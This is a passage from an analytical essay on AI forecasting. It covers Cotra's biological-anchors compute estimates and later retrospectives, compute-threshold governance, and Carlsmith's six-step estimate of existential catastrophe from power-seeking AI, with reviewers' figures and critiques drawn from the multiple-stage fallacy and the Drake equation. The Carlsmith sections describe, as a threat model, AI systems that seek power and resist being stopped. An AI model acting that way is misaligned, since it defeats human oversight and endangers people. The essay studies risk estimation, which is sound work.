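Those two figures differ by a factor of a million, but hardware has since reached both. A single Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts the largest known data centre at the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. If Carlsmith's high figure is enough, people already have enough computing power to run a human-level AI, though they would still have to train one.

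### Six guesses about training

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, assumed that an AI would need about 10¹⁶ operations a second, or about ten times Carlsmith's central figure for the brain. She based her estimate of the total operations needed for training on six biological quantities, which she called anchors, and gave each a weight. She reserved 10 percent of the total weight for the possibility that none of them was right.

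| Anchor | Operations to train the AI | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| One human lifetime | 10²⁴ | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, tasks of seconds to minutes | 10³¹ to 10³⁴ | 20% |
| Human genome | about 10³³ | 10% |
| Brain-sized network, tasks of up to about 12 days | 10³⁴ to 10³⁷ | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, tasks of up to about 30 years | 10³⁷ to 10⁴⁰ | 15% |
| All of evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The lifetime figure is 10¹⁵ operations a second for 10⁹ seconds (about 32 years). Cotra thought machine learning was much less efficient than the brain, so she used this figure only as a starting point and added a penalty for the inefficiency.

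For the three network anchors, Cotra extrapolated from how much data smaller AI models had needed. A brain-sized network would need very roughly 10¹⁵ training examples. If it can learn from each second of experience, training takes 10¹⁶ × 10¹⁵ = 10³¹ operations. If it gets feedback only after 1,000 seconds of work, training takes 1,000 times as many. The genome anchor treats the information in human DNA as what the AI has to learn and counts a whole lifetime as one example.

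Cotra's estimate for evolution assumes that about 10²¹ animals were alive at any time over a billion years, and that the average one had the nervous system of a nematode, a tiny worm, performing 10⁴ operations a second. The total is roughly 10⁴¹ operations. Scott Alexander's 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, gives 10⁴⁵, which is 10,000 times what these inputs yield.

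The midpoint of Cotra's weights falls in the middle of the 12-day anchor, at about 3 × 10³⁵ operations. GPT-3, the largest language model of 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train, twelve orders of magnitude fewer.

To estimate when this gap would close, Cotra projected three trends. She expected the price of an operation to halve every two and a half years. Spending on the largest training run would rise from $1 billion in 2025 to $100 billion in 2040, then grow with the economy. Better algorithms would halve the number of operations needed every two to three years. The report gave a 10 percent chance of "transformative AI" by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100, according to *Biological Anchors*, Alexander's earlier review on Astral Codex Ten.

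### Evolution as an upper bound

Evolution produced human intelligence with about 10⁴¹ operations and without aiming for it, so engineers who are aiming for it should not need more. This puts an upper bound on the requirement that doesn't depend on how the different estimates are weighted.

Some critics object to including nematodes. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) calls their inclusion "pretty damning", since what individual nematodes compute has no bearing on how humans evolved. The objection is fair if the anchor is given a 10 percent weight in a forecast. In an upper bound, however, irrelevant operations only make the figure too high, as the exaggerated fusion rates did in the 1946 report on igniting the atmosphere.

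Other weaknesses could make the figure too low. Cotra counted the computation done by animals' nervous systems but not the computation that a project copying evolution would need to simulate their environment. The estimate is also subject to a selection effect, because only an intelligent species can make it. If most planets with as many worms as Earth never produce an intelligent species, a second attempt to evolve one with 10⁴¹ operations would probably fail.

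Even if 10⁴¹ operations is a sound bound, it is far more computation than anyone can buy. A dollar now pays for very roughly 10¹⁸ operations, so 10⁴¹ would cost about a billion times what the world produces in a year. Computation would have to become 100 billion times cheaper for the cost to fall to a trillion dollars. Epoch AI finds that chip performance per dollar has improved by 49 percent a year since 2023, and at that rate the fall would take more than 60 years. The blogger Nostalgebraist objected that Cotra's whole model was a wrapper for the assumption that Moore's Law, the long decline in the price of computing, would continue. This is largely right for the evolution anchor, because a bound on operations gives a bound on the date only if the trend lasts.

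Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy, defended the method in the Cold Takes post *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, though he agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard. As a bound, the method supports only the claim that human-level AI within the century is plausible enough to prepare for. That is enough for a foundation deciding whether to fund any work on AI, but choosing between projects that would produce results in five years and projects that would take thirty also requires an estimate of when human-level AI will arrive.

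### How the date depends on the growth rates

A simplified version of the model shows how sensitive the date is. Effective computation is the number of operations multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. If it grows by a factor of g each year, and the requirement lies k orders of magnitude above GPT-3, someone will reach it in the year

2020 + k / log₁₀ g

Cotra's three trends combine to give a growth factor, g, of about 2.5 a year. With k at 12, the formula gives 2050, close to the report's median of 2052. The table shows how the date changes with k and g. The middle column changes only the yearly gain from algorithms, from a factor of 1.3 to 3. The last column uses 10.7, the growth factor Alexander's retrospective reports for recent years.

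| Requirement above GPT-3 | Growth of 2.5 a year | Growth of 5.8 a year | Growth of 10.7 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 orders of magnitude | 2045 | 2033 | 2030 |
| 12 orders of magnitude | 2050 | 2036 | 2032 |
| 14 orders of magnitude | 2055 | 2038 | 2034 |
| 17.5 orders of magnitude (evolution) | 2064 | 2043 | 2037 |

At Cotra's growth rate, a hundredfold error in the requirement moves the date by only five years, while the change in algorithmic progress alone moves it by 14 years. Shifting the 15 percent weight on 30-year tasks to the shortest tasks also has a smaller effect, lowering the midpoint by about one and a half orders of magnitude and bringing the date forward by only about four years.

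The formula leaves out limits on spending and power, so its later dates are too early. But it shows that the forecast requires precise growth rates, because an error in one compounds every year. The estimate of the computing requirement, which spans 17 orders of magnitude, can be rougher because the date depends on its logarithm.

### Whether brains are relevant at all

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who expected human-level AI much sooner, rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). His first example is the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 used a similar comparison with the brain to predict strong AI around 2010. Yudkowsky argued that brains and AI programs use computation so differently that nobody can infer how much an AI program needs from how much a brain uses. He also expected researchers to find new methods long before the existing ones reached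 the required scale.

If Yudkowsky is right, the median date has no basis, because it depends on how Cotra weighted comparisons that are all irrelevant. The upper bound would still hold, because he thought AI would need less computation than the anchors implied.

Even reviewers who accepted the comparisons disliked how Cotra combined them. David Roodman's main criticism, in *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*, was of the draft's "ecumenical" approach to its anchors. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence* explains that averaging several noisy measurements of one quantity improves the estimate, but the anchors are rival theories, and their average is only as good as the process that generated the theories.

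Alexander replies that the choice of anchors hardly mattered. He says the highest and lowest roughly cancel out, and that a forecaster would get almost the same date by keeping only the most plausible anchor, a brain-sized network that learns tasks lasting hours to days. He is right about the arithmetic, because that anchor's midpoint is also the midpoint of the whole distribution. He admits that this may have been luck.

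The penalty for inefficient machine learning has a similar problem. Cotra put it at about 2.5 orders of magnitude, partly by comparing dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. In a comment that Alexander reprinted in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, David Schneider-Joseph pointed out that most of these comparisons would have given nearly the same penalty 20 years earlier or later, even though learning algorithms changed enormously in that time.

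Alexander also argues that the new method Yudkowsky expected has not appeared, and that AI has improved mainly through more computation, as Cotra assumed. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence* answers that reasoning models, which compute for longer before they answer, were such a method. Epoch AI's figures partly support this. Its index of AI capabilities rose by 6 points a year for models that don't reason this way, and has risen by 14 a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. Training computation kept growing along the same trend, so it can't explain the acceleration by itself. But developers still build reasoning models on top of large networks of the older kind.

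### A trillion times more computing power

In 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo, another forecaster, made an argument that didn't rely on biological comparisons. He asked what people could build with the methods of 2020 if they suddenly had twelve orders of magnitude (a trillion times) more computing power. They could train language models vastly larger than GPT-3, run evolution in simulated worlds, or simulate a brain in detail. Anyone who thinks at least one of these projects would very probably produce human-level AI should also think the computing power it requires is very probably less than twelve orders of magnitude above that of the 2020 training runs. Cotra had estimated only about a 50% chance that the requirement was that low.

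This argument gives another upper bound, much tighter than the one from evolution. It is stronger than an argument that relies on a single route, because only one of several projects has to work. But its probability estimate is based on imagined projects that nobody can try, and they could all fail for the same reason, for example if nobody knew how to train or test such systems.

To get a date from the bound, a forecaster must also decide how to spread the probability below it. Suppose someone gives the twelve orders of magnitude an 80 percent chance and spreads it evenly. The first six then get 40 percent, but in Cotra's table only the lifetime anchor lies that low, and it has 5 percent. The even spread is an extra assumption, and it is the main reason the date comes out earlier.

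### Training runs since 2020

Cotra's forecast is now old enough to compare with events. According to Epoch AI, the number of operations used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in total. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Newer models may have used more. *AI Loops 101* (Parekh, 2026) cites a New York Times figure of nearly 10²⁷ for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

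Other strong models have used much less computing power. In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations each, including some that advanced the frontier (reported by the Chinese news site 机器之心 in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). Anthropic's Mythos may be an exception. *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes the researcher Ryan Greenblatt's guess that it took around 10²⁷.

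The gain from better algorithms and data is much harder to measure. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates it at about 3× a year, and MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates it at 60×. Epoch AI's review of the evidence, *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), reports published estimates from 1.1× to 300× a year and gives a best guess of 10×, with an 80 percent chance that the true value is between 2× and 50×.

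The next table applies these rates to a 2026 run of 10²⁷ operations, assuming each rate has held for six years. It compares the results with Cotra's midpoint of 3 × 10³⁵ operations at 2020 efficiency.

| Yearly gain from software | Equivalent number of operations in 2020 | Remaining distance to Cotra's midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 × 10²⁸ | factor of 5 million |
| 3 | 7 × 10²⁹ | factor of 400,000 |
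| 10 | 10³³ | factor of 300 |
| 50 | 2 × 10³⁷ | already passed |

Six years after the forecast, nobody can tell from the model whether AI developers are halfway to the computing power needed for human-level AI or have already reached it.

The two growth factors may not be independent, though the model multiplies them as if they were. Epoch AI's review describes experiments in which the transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed 6.3 times less computation than an older design in small training runs, and 26 times less in runs 30 times larger. If much of the measured gain comes from using more computation, a slowdown in spending would slow both factors.

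### What the retrospectives found

Alexander's retrospective traces most of the error in the 2052 date to Cotra's assumption about algorithmic progress. Using Epoch AI figures assembled by the forecaster John Crox, he finds that Cotra was close on spending and chip prices, but that algorithms improved by a factor of about 3 a year, while Cotra had assumed about 1.3.

Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on one study of image recognition, in which the computation needed for a fixed level of performance had halved every 16 months, a gain of a factor of 1.7 a year. She then lowered the estimate because she expected slower progress towards transformative AI than on a narrow task with a clear benchmark. In the simplified formula, this adjustment alone delays the date from 2044 to 2050. Later research suggested raising the estimate instead, because gains are faster on hard tasks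 than on easy ones where researchers have already found the obvious improvements. She acknowledged in the report that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on them than on any other main component.

Crox had assembled those figures to update a 2023 model by the researcher Tom Davidson, which extended Cotra's approach to include AI's contribution to AI research. In *Takeoff speeds update* (2025), Crox raised the growth of effective computation in Davidson's model from about 2.5 times to 12 times a year, which moved the date for automating the whole economy from 2040 to late 2034. Lowering only the computing requirement, by almost four orders of magnitude based on what AI could already do, moved the date from 2040 to 2032. With both changes and some allowance for slower growth, the date was around 2030. Crox assumed a yearly gain from algorithms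 of about threefold, well below the tenfold gain now given as most likely in Epoch AI's review.

By 2022 Cotra had moved her median forecast to 2040, twelve years earlier than in the report. According to Alexander, the report gave less than a 10 percent chance to dates as early as the current median. He cites a criticism by Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, that Cotra entered important growth rates as single numbers rather than ranges. With ranges, the model would have shown much more uncertainty about early dates.

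*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence* judges the record more harshly, arguing that Yudkowsky's forecast was far better and that the late date probably led funders to worse decisions. Open Philanthropy's staff had no official date, but according to one recollection in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, the organisation's typical timeline around 2020 was about 30 years.

### Where AI stands in late 2026

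AI can now do much of what the short-task anchors described, and more. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR, which measures the length of tasks AI can complete, found that Claude Mythos Preview could handle tasks that take people at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's tests can measure. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from its own work (its *Our latest work* lists the results). None met its standard for employees, not even the two that lead its capabilities index, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic has since disclosed an unreleased model that scores well above Fable 5.2.

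These results rule out the lowest anchor. Leading models have used hundreds of times the 10²⁴ operations of a human lifetime, and much better algorithms than those of 2020, but still fall short of a human employee in some respects. The results also count somewhat against the even spread in the version of Kokotajlo's argument above, since effective computation has probably grown by more than six orders of magnitude. Nothing so far contradicts either upper bound.

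Some proposals for controlling AI also depend on how much computation a dangerous model needs. A government that monitors only the largest data centres has to assume that nobody can train such a model in a smaller one. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on LessWrong, argues that McCandlish's disclosure is bad news for international agreements of this kind, because frontier models need less computation than many people thought. A limit set at 10²⁷ operations would have missed most of this year's Claude models, and each year better algorithms let developers train more capable models under any fixed limit.

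OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a limit based on a measured result instead. AI companies would track pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, and would not go past agreed levels until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Such a limit automatically accounts for better algorithms. But Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not reflect the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code.

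## Multiplying the steps to an AI catastrophe

How dangerous human-level AI will be depends on more than when it arrives. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) estimates the chance that by 2070 people will permanently lose power to AI systems they cannot control.

Carlsmith considered AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or political strategy, and that make plans with an accurate idea of what they would gain from having power over people. Because power is useful for almost any goal, a system whose goals differ from what its developers intended may try to gain power and may resist attempts to stop it. He split the path from building such systems to an existential catastrophe into six steps and estimated the probability of each step, assuming all the earlier ones had happened.

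| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
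| 5. The power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The multiplication itself is exact. For any events A, B and C,

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A and B)

whether or not the events are independent. The six probabilities are the uncertain part, and Carlsmith called them subjective and unstable. He rounded the product to 5 percent and thought of adding a point or two for scenarios that nearly fit the six steps. His central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent with his mood. Low and high values for every step gave about 1 and 40 percent.

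In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10 percent. He does not seem to have published new figures for each step, according to *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an essay that reuses his model. Modest changes would have been enough, since raising the two 40 percent figures to 57 percent doubles the product. AI's progress since 2021 has also made the first step much more likely. Setting that step to 100 percent and leaving the others unchanged gives 7.9 percent.

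### How far apart the reviewers were

If all six steps have a probability of 90 percent, the product is 53 percent. If each has a probability of 50 percent, the product is 1.6 percent. The probabilities differ by less than a factor of two at each step, but the products differ by a factor of 34. Raising Carlsmith's first five figures by ten percentage points each gives a product of 12 percent, and lowering them by the same amount gives 1.8 percent. Hardly anyone can tell whether a step like the third has a probability of 40 or 50 percent, so the argument has hidden precision if the decision threshold is between about 1 and 15 percent.

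Carlsmith's employer, Open Philanthropy, asked outsiders to review the report and give their own estimates. Twelve reviewers let it publish their answers, which ranged from 0.00002 percent (the philosopher David Thorstad) to more than 77 percent (Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), a factor of about 4 million. The table compares Carlsmith's estimates with those of Thorstad, the researcher Ben Garfinkel, and Kokotajlo, who had argued from a trillionfold increase in computing power. The last column gives the median estimates of 21 superforecasters, people with very good records in forecasting tournaments, who reviewed the report in 2023.

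| Step | Thorstad | Garfinkel | Carlsmith | Kokotajlo | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Feasible | 75% | 30% | 65% | 77% | 80% |
| 2. Incentives | 20% | 80% | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| 3. Safe systems much harder | 0.1% | 15% | 40% | 75% | 58% |
| 4. Trillion-dollar damage | 30% | 50% | 65% | 90% | 25% |
| 5. Permanent loss of power | 0.5% | 30% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 98% | 75% | 95% | 98% | 40% |
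| Product of the six | 0.00002% | 0.4% | 5% | 44% | 0.2% |
| Overall figure given | 0.00002% | 0.4% | 5% | 65% | 1% |

Most of the gap between Thorstad's estimate and Carlsmith's comes from steps 3 and 5. With Carlsmith's 40 percent for each, Thorstad's product would be 0.7 percent. The superforecasters gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith did to the first three steps, which concern whether dangerous systems will come, and much lower ones to the last three, which concern whether people will fail to contain them.

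The last two rows don't match for Kokotajlo or the superforecasters. The product of a group's median estimates for each step need not equal the group's median overall estimate, which may explain the superforecasters' mismatch. Kokotajlo deliberately chose an overall estimate above the product, partly because he distrusted long chains of steps.

### Why long chains can give answers that are too low

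The standard example of a chain of probabilities gone wrong is the statistician Nate Silver's forecast for Donald Trump in August 2015. Trump was leading the polls for the Republican presidential nomination, but Silver gave him a 2 percent chance of winning it. Hot Air's *Donald Trump's six stages of doom* (2015) reprints the reasoning. Silver thought Trump had a 50 percent chance of surviving each of the six remaining stages of the contest, and 0.5⁶ is about 1.6 percent.

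Trump won the nomination. Events with a 2 percent chance do sometimes happen, but Silver decided that he had made a mistake and not just been unlucky. Morris (2016) describes the long post-mortem that Silver published the following May. Business Insider's *NATE SILVER* reports that Silver admitted in it that the early forecasts had not come from a statistical model. According to a passage quoted in *We didn’t just get unlucky* (2016), 10 or 15 percent would have been entirely appropriate. Over six stages, that works out to 68 to 73 percent per stage, instead of 50.

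Scientific American's *Are Statistics Still Useful in Politics?* objects that the number of stages was arbitrary and that Silver wrongly assumed they were independent. The calculation is valid for dependent stages, though, if each 50 percent is Trump's chance of surviving that stage given that he survived the earlier ones. But 50 percent was probably much too low for the later stages.

Suppose that in August 2015 Trump's support was equally likely to be solid, giving him a 90 percent chance of surviving each stage, or flimsy, giving him a 10 percent chance. His chance of surviving the first stage is then 50 percent, as Silver assumed. But surviving it is strong evidence that his support is solid, so his chance rises to 82 percent at the second stage, 89 percent at the third, and about 90 percent at the rest. His chance of surviving all six is 27 percent, seventeen times as high as if he had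 a 50 percent chance at every stage regardless of the earlier results.

Eliezer Yudkowsky had used Silver's forecast as his example in *The Multiple-Stage Fallacy*. He gave that name to listing the stages on the way to some outcome, giving each a probability, and multiplying them to get a small number. One cause is that people don't imagine vividly enough what they would have learned if the earlier stages had happened. Another is that they avoid probabilities close to 100 percent, so the answer falls with every stage they add. A comment under *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* gives the example of someone who faces ten practically certain steps but is too modest to go above 99 percent for any of them, and so ends up with a total of about 90 percent.

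Estimates of Carlsmith's fifth step are especially prone to the first of these errors. They have to assume that AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power. In that world, the technical problem has proved hard, companies have deployed the systems anyway, and the smaller accidents that Carlsmith expected to come first have not led to an adequate response. Each of these is a reason to expect the next defence to fail too. Carlsmith wrote that things would be "looking dire" by then, but still gave the step only 40 percent.

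Garfinkel was surprised by how low his own product was. In the comments under the *Reviews*, he wrote that 0.4 percent was just the result of multiplying the six figures, and that a direct guess would have been closer to a couple of percent. He was open to the idea that the long chain of steps had biased the answer downwards, and Carlsmith agreed that it might have.

That does not make the direct guess better. In a comment on the *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith replied that not breaking a claim into steps can hide how many things have to happen for it to be true. The blogger titotal defends Silver's method in the same way in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*. A presidential campaign is a long series of obstacles, and a forecaster who ignored them would have overestimated the chances of earlier candidates such as Herman Cain,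 who polled well for a while and then faded.

Carlsmith also rewrote the argument with three steps instead of six, giving them probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 percent, which again multiply to about 5 percent. In another version, he made each step describe something going well and got a 95 percent chance of safety. These versions are weak checks because he had set out to make the figures consistent and was by then used to thinking in terms of the original six steps.

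### Routes that the chain leaves out

The opposite objection is that a catastrophe does not have to follow the listed steps. Someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without the strong incentives of step 2. A developer might accidentally release a system that didn't look attractive to deploy. A system that lacks one of the three abilities in Carlsmith's definition might still seek power. Carlsmith gives these examples himself and concludes that his estimates are lower bounds, even on the risk from power-seeking AI alone. He also deliberately leaves out the danger of people misusing an AI that does as it is told.

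Like Hellman's argument about Cuba, this one covers a single route and is weak because the figures along that route are best guesses. With Garfinkel's figures, the probability of catastrophe by that route is 0.4 percent, less than a tenth of Carlsmith's 5 percent. If Garfinkel is right, 5 percent is a lower bound on the total risk only if the other routes add at least 4.6 percentage points.

The two objections give different reasons why 5 percent may be too low. A longer, more careful list of steps describes a more specific chain, so it covers fewer of the ways things could go wrong. It also gives people more chances to set a probability too low. Neither problem limits how much too high the guesses themselves may be.

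### The Drake equation with ranges instead of guesses

A chain of guesses about life in the galaxy has led to similar trouble for much longer. The Drake equation estimates the number of civilisations in the Milky Way that we could detect:

N = R × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_c × L

R is the number of stars that form each year, f_p is the share of them with planets, and n_e is the number of habitable planets around each star with planets. The next three factors are the share of habitable planets on which life begins, the share of those on which it becomes intelligent, and the share of intelligent species that we could detect. L is how many years such a civilisation lasts.

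Published estimates of the number of alien civilisations range from 0.0003 to 100 million, and 64 percent of them are above 100. With so many civilisations expected, it seems strange that nobody has found any. Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues at Los Alamos about this in 1950, and people still call it the Fermi paradox.

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, argue that the paradox comes from using a single number for each factor. Their toy example multiplies nine factors to get the chance that a star has a civilisation. Each factor is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.2. If every factor is set to its average of 0.1, the chance is one in a billion per star. A galaxy of 100 billion stars would then have 100 civilisations on average, and the probability that it has none is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. But when a computer repeatedly draws the nine factors at random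 from their ranges, the galaxy is empty 21 percent of the time.

The average over all these draws is still 100 civilisations per galaxy, but the expected number is below about 9 in half of them and exceeds 100 in only 18 percent. A few draws in which most factors are high pull the average up.

Sandberg and colleagues then did this for the real equation. When they drew each factor from the values in published papers, they got a mean of 53 million civilisations, a median of 100, and a 30 percent chance that the expected number is below one. With ranges based on their own reading of the science, they got a mean of 27 million, a median of 0.32, a 52 percent chance of fewer than one civilisation in the galaxy, and a 38 percent chance that we are alone in the observable universe.

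Most of the spread comes from one factor, the share of habitable planets on which life begins. Nobody knows how often lifeless chemistry turns into life, and Sandberg and colleagues gave the rate a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. That width is a judgement, but the conclusion does not depend on their estimates for the other factors. With every other factor fixed at the most optimistic published value, the chance that the expected number is below one is still 41 percent. They treated the factors as independent, and report that two plausible sources of correlation, including life spreading from one planet to another, made only a modest difference.

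### Which average to use

What happened to the mean and the median in this example follows from a general rule. Let X₁ to Xₙ be the factors, each of them uncertain. If they are independent, the mean of the product is the product of the means:

E[X₁X₂…Xₙ] = E[X₁] × E[X₂] × … × E[Xₙ]

Replacing each single value with a range that has the same mean therefore leaves the mean of the product unchanged. For example, the means of the seven ranges that Sandberg and colleagues chose for the Drake equation multiply to about 28 million, close to the 27 million from the simulation.

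The median usually falls because each uncertain factor lowers the average logarithm of the product. Whenever X varies, the average of log X is lower than the log of X's average. There are exceptions. For example, a factor that is nearly always 1 and occasionally 0 can raise the median. The fall is large when several factors vary widely on both sides of their means, as most of these do.

If the factors are correlated, the mean moves as well. For two factors,

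E[XY] = E[X] × E[Y] + Cov(X, Y)

where the covariance, Cov(X, Y), is positive if X tends to be high when Y is high. With more than two factors, the mean also rises if they all tend to be high or low together. The table applies this to six steps whose average probability is 50 percent.

| What is known about the six steps | Mean risk | Median risk |
|---|---|---|
| Each has a probability of exactly 50% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
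| Each is equally likely to be 10% or 90%, independently of the others | 1.6% | 0.07% |
| All six are 10% or all six are 90%, with equal chances | 27% | No single value: half the time one in a million, half the time 53% |

The last row repeats the example of Trump's support. Each step is as uncertain as in the row above, but a single unknown fact now determines the outcome of all six.

Anyone who has to decide now whether to pay for protection should use the mean, because the expected loss is the mean risk multiplied by the size of the loss. The mean is also the probability they should assign to the catastrophe. Similarly, someone who knows that a coin has either two heads or two tails, but has no idea which, should assign a 50 percent chance to heads.

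The median can help in deciding whether to do more research before paying to reduce the risk. In the second row of the table, the risk is most likely far below 1.6 percent, so there may be a lot to gain from research. Suppose a programme would remove the whole risk at a cost of 1 percent of the loss. Buying it without further research is worthwhile, because the expected gain is 1.6 percent of the loss minus the 1 percent cost, or about 0.6 percent. A buyer who could first learn the six probabilities would buy in only 7 of the 64 cases, and the expected gain across all 64 would be about 1.3 percent of the loss. Research that settled the question would therefore be worth up to 0.7 percent of the loss, if there were time for it.

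For the Fermi paradox, the relevant figure is how often the galaxy is empty, which neither average quite measures. That figure depends on the low end of the distribution, whereas the mean depends on the high end. In the second row of the table, more than half of the mean comes from the one case in 64 in which every step is at 90 percent. A small mistake about how often the steps are all high together can therefore change the mean a lot while barely changing the median.

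### "Dissolving AI Risk"

*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* applies the method of Sandberg and colleagues to Carlsmith's model. It was an entry in a contest held by the Future Fund, a philanthropic foundation, on the chance of a catastrophe if someone builds human-level AI. The Fund's own estimate was 15 percent, and it had given 3 percent as an example of an answer that would lead it to change its plans.

The essay's author, a health economist by background, asked 42 people interested in AI risk for the probability of each of six steps, slightly different from Carlsmith's. Their average answers were 97, 73, 63, 85, 57 and 87 percent, which multiply to 18.7 percent. Asked directly for the risk of a catastrophe, the same people gave 23.2 percent on average. The author then used the answers to build a range for each step. The main results are a best estimate of 1.6 percent and the claim that the risk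 is more likely than not below 3 percent.

If the six steps are drawn independently from the respondents' answers, the mean risk stays at 18.7 percent, so the 1.6 percent figure must describe a typical case rather than the mean. The drop from 18.7 to 1.6 percent therefore doesn't show that AI is safer than the respondents thought. The Fund's 3 percent was a probability of catastrophe, so it should be compared with the mean. The essay's method doesn't support its conclusion that people who work on AI risk systematically overestimate it. Its advice to spend more on finding out whether the risk is high or low is much better supported, because such research is valuable when the mean and median are far apart.

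Drawing the steps' probabilities independently is also doubtful, because someone who expects AI to be hard to align tends to expect companies to be careless and governments to be slow. Nine of Carlsmith's reviewers gave a figure for all six steps. With Carlsmith added as a tenth, multiplying the average figures for the steps gives 5.6 percent, but averaging the ten people's own products gives 10.6 percent. The second result is higher because the pessimists gave high figures for several steps at once, and some of the optimists gave low ones in the same way. The median of the ten products is 4.3 percent.

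The six steps probably share causes, such as how well anyone will understand the inside of an AI system by the time it matters. The survey answers in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* are some evidence for this, since the average direct estimate of the overall risk was higher than the product of the average estimates for each step, though respondents may also have been allowing for routes outside the six steps. Disagreement among the ten respondents is harder to interpret, because it is not the same as one person's uncertainty, and pessimists may give high estimates for every step because of temperament rather than a shared cause.

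### Multiplying the ways to survive

The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne turned the whole procedure round. They asked what would have to be true for humanity to survive and listed four "survival stories". AI might never become powerful enough to destroy humanity because of scientific obstacles. People might ban the research that would get it there. Very powerful systems might have goals that keep them from destroying us. Or people might reliably detect and disable the systems that want to. If the list is complete, a catastrophe requires all four stories to fail, so its probability is

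P(1 fails) × P(2 fails, given that 1 fails) × P(3 fails, given that 1 and 2 fail) × P(4 fails, given that 1, 2 and 3 fail)

Someone who doubts all four survival stories, and gives each a 10 percent chance of coming true if those before it fail, gets a 66 percent risk of catastrophe. If the same person gives each of Carlsmith's six steps to catastrophe a 10 percent chance, the risk is one in a million. A general distrust of specific claims about the future can therefore support either a high or a low estimate of the risk, depending on which claims the argument lists.

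Soares made a related complaint about Carlsmith's report. He argued that many things have to go right together for humanity to survive, so the probability of survival, rather than catastrophe, should be the product of several probabilities. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne treat any one of four developments as enough for survival. Both descriptions can fit the same future, because each of the four developments needs several things to go right. For example, a ban on research works only if enough countries agree to it, enforce it and keep it up.

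Leonard Dung's published reply, *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, praises the method but argues that it tends to overestimate the risk, because the list may leave out ways to survive. Its example is a world with many superhuman AI systems, most with goals that humans would reject, where none can take over because the others would stop it. This case does not fit the four stories well, since people do not oversee these systems in any ordinary sense and AI has not stopped improving. If such a balance of power had a 30 percent chance after the other four had failed, the doubter's 66 percent would fall to 46.

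Dung points out that completing the list with a fifth story called "anything else" doesn't help, since nobody can estimate the probability of scenarios they haven't thought of. For the same reason, defining a story broadly doesn't help if the person estimating its probability has only one version in mind.

Dung proposes using both methods together. Carlsmith's kind of argument leaves out ways to fail and so gives a lower bound on the risk, while survival stories leave out ways to survive and so give an upper bound. If the lower bound is above the upper bound, at least one of the estimates must be wrong. This check is useful, but two estimates that pass it may still both be wrong, especially if the same person made them with the same general outlook. Survival stories also give an upper bound only if no story's chance of failing is underestimated. Someone too optimistic about alignment can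 underestimate the total risk even after leaving out some stories.

### When the product is a bound

Carlsmith's product would be a true lower bound if each of his six figures were one, but that condition is hard to meet. His low values, whose product is about 1 percent, come closer to meeting it than his central ones, though they are also guesses about what a reasonable person might think. Replacing only his central figure for step 3, 40 percent, with Thorstad's 0.1 percent lowers the product from 5 percent to 0.013 percent.

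Even when the threshold for action is low, modest errors in each step can defeat the argument. Suppose someone would act on any risk above 0.1 percent. Carlsmith's 5 percent is about 50 times that, but if each of his six figures is twice as high as it should be, the true product is 0.08 percent, which is below the threshold. In the expert estimates that Mosleh and Feldman collected, nearly half of the probabilities were off by at least a factor of two. Six errors that large in the same direction would be unlikely if they were independent, but one person chose all the figures, and Carlsmith notes that he and the people he talks to most were already worried about the subject.

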